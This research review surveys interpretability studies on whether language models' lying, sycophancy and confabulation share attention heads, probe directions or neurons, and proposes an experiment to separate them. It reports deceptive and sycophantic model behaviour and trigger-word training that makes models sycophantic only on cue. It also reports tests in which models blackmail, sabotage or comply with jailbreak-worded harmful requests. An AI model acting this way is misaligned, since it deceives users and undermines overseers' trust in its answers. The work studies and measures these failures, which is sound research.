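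The top 20 heads also tended to produce similar outputs in sycophancy and factual lying, with an average cosine similarity between 0.43 and 0.81 in six models. In five of those models, however, at least one of the 20 heads had outputs that pointed in somewhat opposite directions in the two tasks. Another model, Gemma-3-27B, had a head overlap far above chance but an average cosine similarity of only 0.06. Pandey excluded it because unusually large outputs in its first layer distorted the ranking. Its results also show that a count of shared heads can be misleading on its own.

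Even a shared direction may represent something broader than falsehood. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey used a sparse autoencoder to list the 100 features most involved in each task, and 41 appeared on the lists for both sycophancy and factual lying. But a task that only required sorting film reviews into positive and negative also shared 24 features with sycophancy and 32 with factual lying. The tasks probably overlap partly because they all involve evaluating a statement, whether or not for its truth.

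Jain and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Of their three modes of sycophancy, flattery had the most concentrated directions but no attention head of its own, and they conclude that the two kinds of evidence "do not line up". How separate two behaviors look can therefore depend on whether a researcher measures attention heads or directions.

### Training against sycophancy

Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model but with different post-training, so Pandey could compare them as a natural experiment. Llama-3.3 agreed with 3.5% of false beliefs, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1. The number of shared heads fell much less, from 57 to 51 out of 72. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3, compared with 10.5 in Llama-3.1.

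Meta may have changed many things between the two releases, so Pandey also ran a controlled version, training a Mistral model and a small Gemma model on 1,000 pairs of replies. The training rewarded the models for correcting users who were wrong and agreeing with users who were right. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Probes trained on sycophancy detected false statements almost as well as before, with changes in AUROC of less than 0.03.

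Pandey describes this as training that masks the circuit without removing it. A less worrying description is that the training gave the model no reason to lose its error detector, because it has to detect that users are wrong in order to correct them. Either way, training changed the behavior but not the detector, so whatever determines how the model responds to a detected error must be at least partly separate from the detector. This again favors a shared detector with separate overrides. The probe results can't show whether the models also became less willing to lie on instruction, as they would if a single mechanism controlled honesty.

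Pandey tested whether a direction found for one behavior affects the other. Before training, removing the lying direction from Mistral reduced sycophancy by 14%, but removing the sycophancy direction increased the gap between its responses to true and false statements by 11%. If one direction governed both behaviors, removing either direction should have weakened both. After training, removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by 22%, and removing the sycophancy direction reduced the gap by 18%. The two behaviors are therefore connected, but only loosely, and training can change the connection.

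### Where truth probes fail

Ying and colleagues began with directions instead of heads. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils.
- Logical, such as a valid or invalid inference.
- Fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring.
- Ethical, meaning whether an action is generally considered wrong.

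Each statement was placed in the assistant's reply, and the activations of Llama-3.3-70B were recorded while it processed the words. A probe trained on the activations for any one type of statement could detect falsehoods of the other types well. It also worked on some older tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading.

Two further sets gave very different results. For sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the user stated the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both groups, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting agreement.

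The other set contained what Ying and colleagues call "expectation-inverted" lies. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so a true statement counted as a lie because it went against what the user had asked for.

Probes trained on the five truth types scored only about 0.55 on both sets. The sycophantic result is more informative because those replies contradict an answer the model would otherwise give. If lying and sycophancy shared one truth signal, a probe for it should have detected those sycophantic replies.

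The expectation-inverted result is weaker evidence about lying, because a true statement from a model told to be dishonest is a failure to follow instructions and does not contradict the model's knowledge. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would get every label backward and score 0. The score of about 0.55 suggests that the probes mixed a signal for truth with one for what the prompt requested. Jayabahu's probes fitted only on conversations with allies had the same problem, but only at later layers, and at middle layers they detected the true answer.

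### Why a different cosine predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions to explain when a probe would transfer from one set to another. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly. It was close to zero for most pairs of sets, including definitional and empirical statements, even though a probe trained on the definitional statements detected empirical falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.99.

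They got much better predictions from the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

*weighted cosine(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))*

Here *a* and *b* are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. Without Σ, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

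Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. One varies a great deal across the test data, with a variance of 100, and the other barely varies, with a variance of 0.01. One probe has the direction (1, 3) and the other has (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

*(1 × 1 − 3 × 3) / 10 = −0.8*

so they appear to be nearly opposite. The weighted version is

*(1 × 1 × 100 − 3 × 3 × 0.01) / (100 + 0.09) ≈ 0.998*

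so they are almost the same. The probes disagree only about a number that hardly ever changes, and that disagreement has almost no effect on their scores. Real activations resemble this example. Those in Ying and colleagues' data had 8,192 numbers each, but most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions.

Across all pairs of sets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the reason for this close relationship as an open problem, but much of it follows from the formula. A probe scores each example by taking the dot product of its direction and the activations, so *aᵀΣb* is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the whole expression is their correlation on the test data. If one probe separates true from false almost perfectly on that data, any probe whose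 scores closely follow it must also do well.

The 98% therefore mostly reflects how probes behave, and only secondarily anything about truth. Ying and colleagues found similarly close relationships in simulations with artificial data unrelated to truth. The measure is still useful because it shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two behaviors have separate representations. This includes the low cosine between factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, although poor transfer between probes also supported the conclusion that those two are represented separately.

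### A general direction that does not help

The general direction comes from a probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the sets together, including both kinds of lie. This probe did about as well on each set as a probe trained on that set alone.

A single probe can detect both factual errors and sycophantic lies even if the model has no general mechanism for the two. The model might represent factual errors along one direction and sycophantic lies along another at right angles to it. A probe that adds the two directions together would then work, as long as the activation along each stays fairly constant when the other one matters. Training on all the datasets at once would find that sum, which would look like a universal truth signal even though no component of the model used it as one.

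Ying and colleagues found evidence of both general and specific directions. They trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first few directions all worked across the sets. After removing these and others that several sets shared, they still found directions that detected falsehoods in one set but were close to chance on most of the others. They therefore describe truthfulness as a spectrum of directions from general to narrow.

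Their steering test used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question they measured

*gap = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)*

and then steered the model along one direction at a time. The specific directions increased the gap by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These are small effects. An increase of 0.05 makes the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and a decrease of 0.07 makes it about 7% less likely. Most of the useful specific directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general one made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

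The result is evidence against a single direction that controls honesty, but the test involved no users and no pressure to agree. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the gap more than the general one did, unsurprisingly, because it comes from cases where a user has a stake in the answer. The general direction includes some of the same variation, so it might be better at reducing sycophancy than at improving answers to plain questions.

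### How both findings can hold

Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both Pandey and Ying et al. studied Llama-3.3-70B. Sycophancy and factual lying shared 51 of their top 72 heads in that model, but truth probes scored about 0.55 on its sycophantic lies. These results are compatible because shared heads can write different directions. Pandey did not compare the directions in this model, so we don't know how far apart they are.

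Pandey did test probes in smaller models, but at a different point from Ying and colleagues. Pandey used activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the user's claim and is about to judge it. Ying and colleagues averaged activations over the words of the reply. By then the model has committed to an answer, and its activations may reflect that commitment as well as any judgment about the claim.

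The experiments also used different examples. Pandey included every wrong belief, whatever the model said next, while Ying and colleagues included only cases in which the model changed its answer, which it did on 8.5% of their questions. The truth signal should be weakest in those cases if a stated opinion sometimes stops the model from retrieving its own answer, as Chen and colleagues found in smaller models. The formats also varied more in Ying's experiment, where a sycophantic reply named a lettered option after a long biography and the truth statements were plain sentences. Pandey's prompts were short and similar across the tasks.

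According to Pandey, another reason is that ordinary probes learn details of their own task as well as the signal the tasks share. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) offers some support, since its probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better to new datasets when they used only a few directions instead of the full activations. But Pandey's successful probes used the full activations at one layer and still transferred with an AUROC of about 0.84, so this can't be the whole explanation.

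An earlier experiment also found more separation than Pandey did. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked small Gemma and Llama models a question, then expressed doubt about the answer without suggesting another. They trained a probe on each attention head to detect when a model would abandon a correct answer, and compared these probes with truthfulness probes from earlier work. In Gemma, the two kinds of probe shared only about a third of their top 32 heads, and the average cosine between them was −0.22.

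That figure is an ordinary cosine, so it means little by itself, but the steering results are more convincing. Steering Gemma toward truthfulness made its answers more accurate both before and after the user's challenge, but the model abandoned correct answers about as often as it did without steering. Steering it against sycophancy made it abandon fewer correct answers and left its accuracy roughly the same. This is evidence for separate controls for the two behaviors, although they could still rely on the same detector.

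Pandey attributes the low overlap to differences in prompt format. Differences in the kind of pressure are another likely reason. Chen and colleagues found that plain doubt and a stated opinion work through largely different heads, so Genadi and colleagues may have studied a different mechanism for producing wrong answers than the one Pandey's prompts trigger.

### What post-training changes

Truth probes detected sycophantic lies less well after post-training, which suggests that the models' representations of these lies had shifted away from those of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The shift was clear in the Llama models, but in two Qwen models it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly, so its measured size depends partly on the method.

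The evidence that post-training makes models more sycophantic is also weaker than it seems. Gupta and colleagues note that many base models can barely answer questions in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When the researchers gave base and post-trained models plain text instead, the base models often followed hints toward a wrong answer. Post-training made this significantly less common in four of six model families, and more common in one. These results concern behavior and don't contradict the probe scores, but they weaken the case for using those scores to explain a rise in sycophancy.

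Gupta and colleagues also replaced some of the weights of the assistants' hint-following heads with the corresponding weights from base models. The assistants followed hints about as often as before, so post-training had apparently not created the behavior by changing those weights. Fine-tuning a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant replies, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in a chat format as often as a fully trained assistant.

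Later training can still strengthen the effect. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints had more influence after a final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. For two of the models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved the influence of a user's suggestion on each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. The training had changed how much the model used a circuit that it already had. Pandey's results are consistent with this. The shared heads were already partly in place in the one base model tested, and they survived training that nearly eliminated sycophancy.

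## Whether confabulation and sycophancy share components

Pandey's experiments on shared attention heads left out confabulation. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six open models for neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers to trivia questions. They then raised and lowered that activity to see whether the models became more or less sycophantic.

### Neurons that predict false answers

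A neuron here is a single unit inside an MLP. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons.

Gao and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. A model that gets a question wrong all ten times probably can't retrieve the answer, so these errors should mostly be confabulations and sincere errors, with few knowing misreports.

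For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer itself:

*contribution = size of the neuron's own output / size of the layer's whole output*

They trained a linear classifier to detect false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is false, are the "H-Neurons" (H for hallucination). H-Neurons made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and Llama-3.1-8B had about nine.

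The table shows how accurately the classifier detected false answers, in percent. Half the answers in each set were false, so guessing would score 50%. The figures in parentheses are for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
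| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifiers learned only from trivia, so their results on biomedical questions are good evidence that the signal is not specific to one set of questions. Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model and setting, but the Llama-3.1-8B classifier scored 43.1% on questions about invented things, worse than both guessing and random neurons. The evidence for H-Neurons, like the evidence for Pandey's shared heads, is weakest in Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose lying and sycophancy researchers have studied most closely.

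The high scores on invented things may also be weaker evidence than they seem. One question is who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Since no true answer exists, the faithful replies are presumably those that decline to name anyone. A refusal is very different text from a made-up company name, and random neurons were enough to distinguish the two 81% of the time in Mistral-7B.

Another difficulty is that questions a model always gets wrong tend to be about more obscure subjects than those it always gets right. Some H-Neurons might therefore respond to obscurity, as Cheang and colleagues' probes may have done.

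### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a number from 0 to 3. Zero switches them off, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples them. They then measured how often each model went along with four kinds of prompt:

- A question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers.
- A passage containing false information, for example about Marie Curie, and a question to answer from it.
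- Pushback from a user who doubts a correct answer.
- A harmful request, worded to get past the model's safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, going from no activity to triple activity raised compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

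Compliance did not always rise steadily. With false premises and harmful requests, it fluctuated or briefly fell in some models at intermediate settings. As scaling increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes activations outside the model's normal range. That is plausible, but it applies equally to the increases. Amplification might make a model more compliant partly by damaging it, since a damaged model could also drop a correct answer when a user doubts it. Scaling random neurons would have tested this, but Gao and colleagues describe a random-neuron control only for detection.

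The pushback test also covers only plain doubt. Chen and colleagues traced responses to plain doubt and responses to a stated opinion to largely different heads. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* found that sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters in two small Llama models, and that probes transferred very well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. An effect found with plain doubt may therefore not extend to a user who insists on 1931.

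A more serious gap is that none of the four tests includes a plain question that the model can't answer. The question about cats' feathers is the closest, but a model that answers it may well know that cats have no feathers. The neurons predict confabulated answers, and changing them affects sycophancy, but the scaling experiment doesn't show that they cause confabulation. Other neurons that looked relevant have turned out to have no effect, such as the 500 that Galeone and colleagues switched off in a small Gemma model.

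### Confabulation as a form of compliance

Gao and colleagues explain their results with a hypothesis they call over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means sacrificing truth, safety or integrity. Someone who asks a question expects an answer, and a model that doesn't know when the bridge opened can give one only by making up a date. A model that abandons 1937 when a user doubts it is also giving the response that seems to be expected. Gao and colleagues compare this to people who lie to win approval.

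This is a version of the hypothesis that confabulation and sycophancy share a compliance step. It predicts the results of the scaling experiment, including the effect on harmful requests, which a fault in factual recall would not explain.

A rival explanation is that the neurons signal uncertainty. A model that is less certain of a fact should more readily accept a false premise, trust a passage or yield to a user who doubts the fact. Uncertainty would therefore explain three of the four results without over-compliance. It explains the results on harmful requests less well, because refusing them doesn't usually depend on how certain the model is of a fact. The harmful-request test is therefore the best evidence for over-compliance, although it is also one of the two tests in which some models behaved erratically.

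The way Gao and colleagues chose the neurons doesn't favor their explanation over the rival one. The model complied by answering in both groups of examples, correctly in one and wrongly in the other, so the groups differ in what the model knew. They could have isolated a tendency to answer by comparing made-up answers with replies of "I don't know" to equally obscure questions, but they excluded questions the model declined to answer.

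They also traced the neurons back to the base models, before any post-training. The same classifiers still ranked false answers above true ones, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia in the Mistral models. Post-training changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. On a scale where 1 marks the neuron that changed least and a random set would average 0.5, these neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small but only somewhat above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

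A base model continues text and has no particular user to please. If the same neurons matter in a base model, "compliance" must mean something simpler than wanting approval, perhaps a tendency to fill in whatever the text leads up to, such as a year after "The bridge opened in". Gao and colleagues similarly argue that training to predict text rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true.

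### Whether these particular neurons matter

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B and on MedGemma-4B, a medical model from the same family. Detection replicated on trivia, biomedical questions and questions from web searches, with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63 respectively for Gemma-3-4B.

Cavus and colleagues then asked whether the method had found the right neurons or only some useful ones. Penalizing the number of neurons is known to make the selection unstable, because if two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one, and a small change in the data can decide which one it keeps. They found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions had a close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose activity correlated above 0.7 with that of the selected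 one.

The selection was accordingly only moderately stable. Cavus and colleagues redrew the training examples at random five times and compared the resulting sets of neurons:

*similarity = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set*

The similarity between sets of selected neurons averaged 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions. Two sets of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 share about six. When the researchers used a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons still ranked among the top.

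No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, when almost none would be expected by chance, but the biomedical and web selections shared none. Yet a classifier trained on any one set detected false answers in the other two, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. Probably, many correlated neurons carry the signal and each selection includes only a few of them.

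*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models on six subjects and reached a more negative conclusion, that hallucination is not a single mechanism. Its classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on but 0.56 on a different one. The subjects included judging the mood of financial news, making moral judgments and finding security flaws in code, and the paper counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. A model that misreads the tone of a sentence has that sentence in its prompt, so its mistake has little in common with making up a date. Together with the transfer results from Cavus and colleagues, this suggests that the signal carries over between sets of factual questions but not to mistakes in general.

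Cavus and colleagues also switched the selected neurons off. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% for MedGemma on biomedical questions, drops of 2.4 and 0.9 points. Both drops were statistically significant. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 and 1.9 points. Cavus and colleagues report that switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the drops, and give figures of 0.482 and 0.504 for those neurons. If these are accuracies, as they appear to be, the random neurons shifted the results by 1.4 and 1.8 points, and the evidence that the selected neurons have a special effect would be very weak.

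Removing "hallucination neurons" made answers less accurate, possibly because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers. If the neurons push a model to guess, removing them should make it decline more often and lose some lucky guesses. The drop in accuracy is therefore equally compatible with over-compliance and with slight damage to the model. The two studies also selected neurons differently. Gao and colleagues set the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia with the neurons suppressed, which favors neurons whose removal does little harm. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty and ended up with nine neurons for trivia, compared with about 35 in the original work on the same model.

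These results undermine the idea that confabulation happens in a particular handful of neurons. Cavus and colleagues did not test false premises, pushback or harmful requests, so they did not retest the link between confabulation and sycophancy, which still rests on one set of experiments. The substitute neurons also make that link harder to interpret. If dozens of interchangeable neurons carry the signal for false answers, sycophancy might depend on only some of them, or on something else that correlates with them. Neither group selected neurons separately for sycophancy and counted the overlap, as Pandey did with attention heads.

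### A shared cause in the model's character

Confabulation and sycophancy might share a cause at a higher level than neurons, in the character that a model displays. Researchers represent a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy, as a "persona vector", which is a direction in the model's activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the directions for those two traits through pretraining and found that they changed most early on. Like the H-Neurons, they therefore exist before post-training.

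If a single trait controlled honesty, training a model to be sycophantic should also make it fabricate more, and training it to be malicious might make it do both. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on replies written in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic or "hallucinatory". The replies answered questions from a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. Each trait also appeared in other subjects, the sycophantic and hallucinatory traits much more strongly than the evil one.

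That comparison scored each model on its own trait, so it shows that a trait spreads across subjects but not whether training one trait also produces the others. Two other results are evidence against a single trait behind both malice and factual error. Training the models on incorrect advice, with no character attached, produced almost no malice. Training them to be evil barely changed their scores on MMLU, while incorrect advice lowered those scores. This evidence is limited because the measure of malice counted only clear harmful or unethical intent, and a multiple-choice test gives a model little room to make things up.

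The hallucinatory character is also a poor stand-in for confabulation. *Steering at the Source* (2026), another study of such traits, defines its hallucination persona as one that fabricates to seem knowledgeable when it is uncertain, which is bluffing. Su and colleagues produced their training data by instructing a model to play the character, so the model probably fabricated some replies where it could have given correct advice. If the hallucinatory and sycophantic characters turned out to share much internally, the shared part might be playing a character on request.

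Models can learn to show a trait only in certain contexts. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples that displayed a trait, each preceded by a trigger word, mixed with 500 ordinary examples. The models expressed the trait strongly after the trigger and hardly at all without it. They had learned when to be sycophantic, which is hard to describe as a change in one general level of honesty.

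### How far character training reaches

Anthropic has published mixed evidence on how widely character training changes a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two older Claude models and tested them in fictional dilemmas where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining such opportunities lowered its rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

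A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and gave better results on a broader audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Neither kind of material resembled the tests, so both must have changed something more general than the model's response to particular situations.

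Later in the year, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' claim that some kinds of training generalize much further than others. They also found that training on cases close to the test improved the test score without improving separate audits.

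Results from elsewhere also vary in how far the effects of training spread. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not extend to realistic conversations and tasks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes both extremes. In one case, a quirk that developers trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model. At the other extreme, naming a trait in training prompts reduces its appearance elsewhere.

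Wide effects on blackmail and sabotage are weak evidence about confabulation and sycophancy, because a model could become much less willing to harm people and still make up the date a bridge was built. Character might affect confabulation in one way, though. When Kutasov and colleagues taught models facts about the constitution through conversations instead of documents, the models did worse on tests of recall and hallucination. They suggest that a model trained to state facts it has not yet learned could come to treat the assistant as a character who makes things up. If so, fabricating can be part of a character, but the model would have learned it separately from any habit of agreeing with users.

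Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, with each method targeting one failure. The best methods also worked on new tests of the failure they targeted. If the method that reduced deception also reduced sycophancy, that would be evidence of a shared cause.

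### A tendency to answer is not a mechanism of honesty

If Gao and colleagues are right, a model has an adjustable tendency to supply what a prompt calls for. In the bridge cases, reducing this tendency would make the model without a date in (a) more likely to write "I don't know", and the model in (c) more likely to keep 1937 when the user insists on 1931. The model in (b) might even decline to lie. Judged only by its outputs, the model would seem more honest.

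But the adjustment would apply whether or not the model's answer was true. After giving the wrong year, a less compliant model would be more likely to reject a user's accurate correction. Shapira and colleagues saw something like this when they removed the weights behind giving in to users. A mechanism of honesty would have to respond differently to true and false corrections.

The H-Neurons experiments could not have revealed this difference. In all four tests, going along with the prompt was wrong, so any general reluctance to comply would have improved the score. The tests included no true premises, accurate passages, justified corrections or harmless requests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to reduce hallucination while keeping a model helpful.

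The harmful requests show the distinction most clearly, because instructions for building a weapon can be accurate and a model that supplies them may not be lying. If the same neurons affect both those replies and sycophantic ones, they control something broader than honesty. A model with those neurons turned down could then still lie about the bridge's date for a reason unrelated to the user's wishes.

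## How an experiment could tell the cases apart

Researchers have mostly studied confabulation, lying, sycophancy and indifference to truth in separate experiments, with different prompts and questions and often different models. If a probe works on lies but fails on sycophantic answers, any of those differences could be the reason. An experiment in which one model produced the same false sentence in every case would remove most of these differences.

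### One false sentence from five prompts

The experimenter picks a real bridge that opened in 1937 but is so obscure that the model, asked repeatedly without a document, gives no year reliably. Every prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "The bridge opened in" and four options: 1931, 1934, 1937 and "an unknown year". The text before that varies in four respects:

- Knowledge: a document about the bridge gives the year as 1937, gives it as 1931 or leaves it out.
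- Instruction: the prompt asks for the correct year, or tells the model to mislead a reader who hasn't seen the document.
- User pressure: the user has no view about the year, or insists on 1931.
- Task: the sentence belongs in a reference work, or in a lively brochure where any of the years will do.

The plain version asks for the correct year to use in a reference work, with no pressure from the user. If the document leaves out the year, an answer of 1931 is a confabulation. If the document wrongly gives 1931, the same answer is a sincere error. In the other three cases, the document gives 1937 and the experimenter adds either the instruction to mislead, the insistent user, or the brochure.

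In those three cases, the experiment also has to check that the model can use the document. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which includes a study of lie detection, counts a false reply as a lie only if the model otherwise answers correctly on the same statement. Here, the model has to answer 1937 when it gets the document and the plain question.

The experimenter compares activations only across runs in which the model itself chose 1931, so that the final words are identical. The experiment needs several hundred bridges with different correct years, because a probe could otherwise succeed just by recognizing the number 1931.

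### Measuring dependence on the document

The simplest measurement ignores the activations. The experimenter changes the year in the document and counts how often the model writes 1931:

*dependence = rate of "1931" when the document says 1931 − rate of "1931" when it says 1937*

The figures in this table are invented to show how the measure works.

| How the model answers | "1931" when the document says 1931 | "1931" when the document says 1937 | Dependence, in percentage points |
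|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 98% | 2% | 96 |
| To mislead | 3% | 60% | −57 |
| To agree with a user who says 1931 | 99% | 85% | 14 |
| To fill in a brochure | 31% | 30% | 1 |

The honest model writes the year given in its document. The liar avoids that year, so the liar's dependence is negative, but it is well above −100 because the liar can also write 1934. Confabulation has no row because its document contains no year to change. The first row includes sincere error, which occurs when an honest model reads a document that says 1931.

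Other papers also measure how much a text influences an answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a persuasion score, which measures how far a text changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the text shifts those probabilities toward a chosen target. For the bridge, a simple signed difference is enough. The Bullshit Index drops the sign, so it can't separate the honest model from the liar.

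Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an example of why counting false answers is not enough. A system flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say that it did. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't say so, which looks like deception. But it says it traded half the time whether or not it did, so its answer doesn't depend on whether it traded.

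Shkolnikov also points out that a model can strongly favor the true answer and still write a false one, because programs often pick the model's words partly at random. The experimenter should therefore calculate the rates from the probabilities the model gives to the four options, as well as from what it writes.

The last two rows are hard to tell apart. With only 50 runs of each version, the margin of error would be about 10 points for the sycophantic model and 18 for the brochure writer, so their scores of 14 and 1 could easily come from the same true value. More runs would show whether the scores differ, but wouldn't explain the difference. A very compliant model could write 1931 100% and 99% of the time in the two versions, for a dependence of 1, and a brochure writer that occasionally used the document could score 14.

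Changing the user's year as well would show that the sycophantic model's answer follows the user's, but not whether the model had detected the conflict with the document or just copied the year.

### Strengthening the error signal

An intervention could help to answer that. In separate runs, the experimenter asks the model to check each year against the document, and finds the direction in the model's activations that separates years that conflict with the document from years that match it. All the main prompts list the option "1931" after the document, so the experimenter can measure this error signal at the same place in each prompt and then multiply it, say by three.

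If the sycophantic model's signal marks 1931 as wrong but the user's insistence outweighs it, strengthening the signal should change some of the model's answers to 1937. The brochure writer should keep choosing 1931 about 30% of the time, because its choice of year doesn't depend on the signal. The liar should write 1931 at least as often as before, because it uses the signal to pick a false year.

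Multiplying the signal is better than adding a fixed amount. A fixed amount could push answers toward or away from one option regardless of the document, as may have happened when Jayabahu steered a Qwen model. Multiplication also does little when there is no signal, so it should leave confabulation roughly unchanged.

If the sycophantic model doesn't change its answer, it may never have formed the signal. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest this could happen when a user states an opinion. Or the intervention may be ineffective. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that editing a model's activations gave them only limited control over its moves in a simple maze game, even where a probe could read those activations easily. When they replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its moves followed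 the new text.

An unchanged brochure is therefore informative only if the same intervention changes the sycophantic answer in the same model. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the experimenter should also try swapping that reasoning between cases.

### What the rival hypotheses predict

The same prompts can test the four hypotheses about shared mechanisms. The experimenter finds an intervention that works in one case, such as switching off a set of attention heads the model needs for lying, and applies it unchanged to the other cases.

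| Hypothesis | What should happen | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | An intervention that stops the lies also makes the sycophantic model and the brochure writer answer 1937, and the confabulating model choose "an unknown year". | It stops the lies but leaves another case as it was, although a different intervention can repair that case. |
| A shared detector with separate overrides | Erasing the error signal disturbs both lying and sycophancy. Disabling the override behind lies leaves sycophancy as it was. | Disabling the override behind lies also stops sycophancy, or erasing the signal that lying needs has no effect on sycophancy. |
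| A shared compliance step | Disabling it reduces lies, sycophantic answers and unsupported guesses together, and makes the model less willing to accept correct suggestions. | It stops the lies without reducing the others, or reduces false agreement without affecting correct suggestions. |
| Fully separate mechanisms | Each intervention changes only the case in which the experimenter found it. | An intervention carries over to another case and has a much larger effect there than comparable random changes. |

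Erasing the error signal would remove the information the lying model uses to avoid 1937, so it would sometimes write that year, and its dependence would rise from −57 toward zero. The sycophantic model's dependence would fall toward zero as the document lost what little influence it had.

Testing the compliance hypothesis requires an extra prompt in which going along with the user is right. In this prompt, the document leaves out the year, and a user who attended the opening says it was 1937. A less compliant model should choose "an unknown year" more often.

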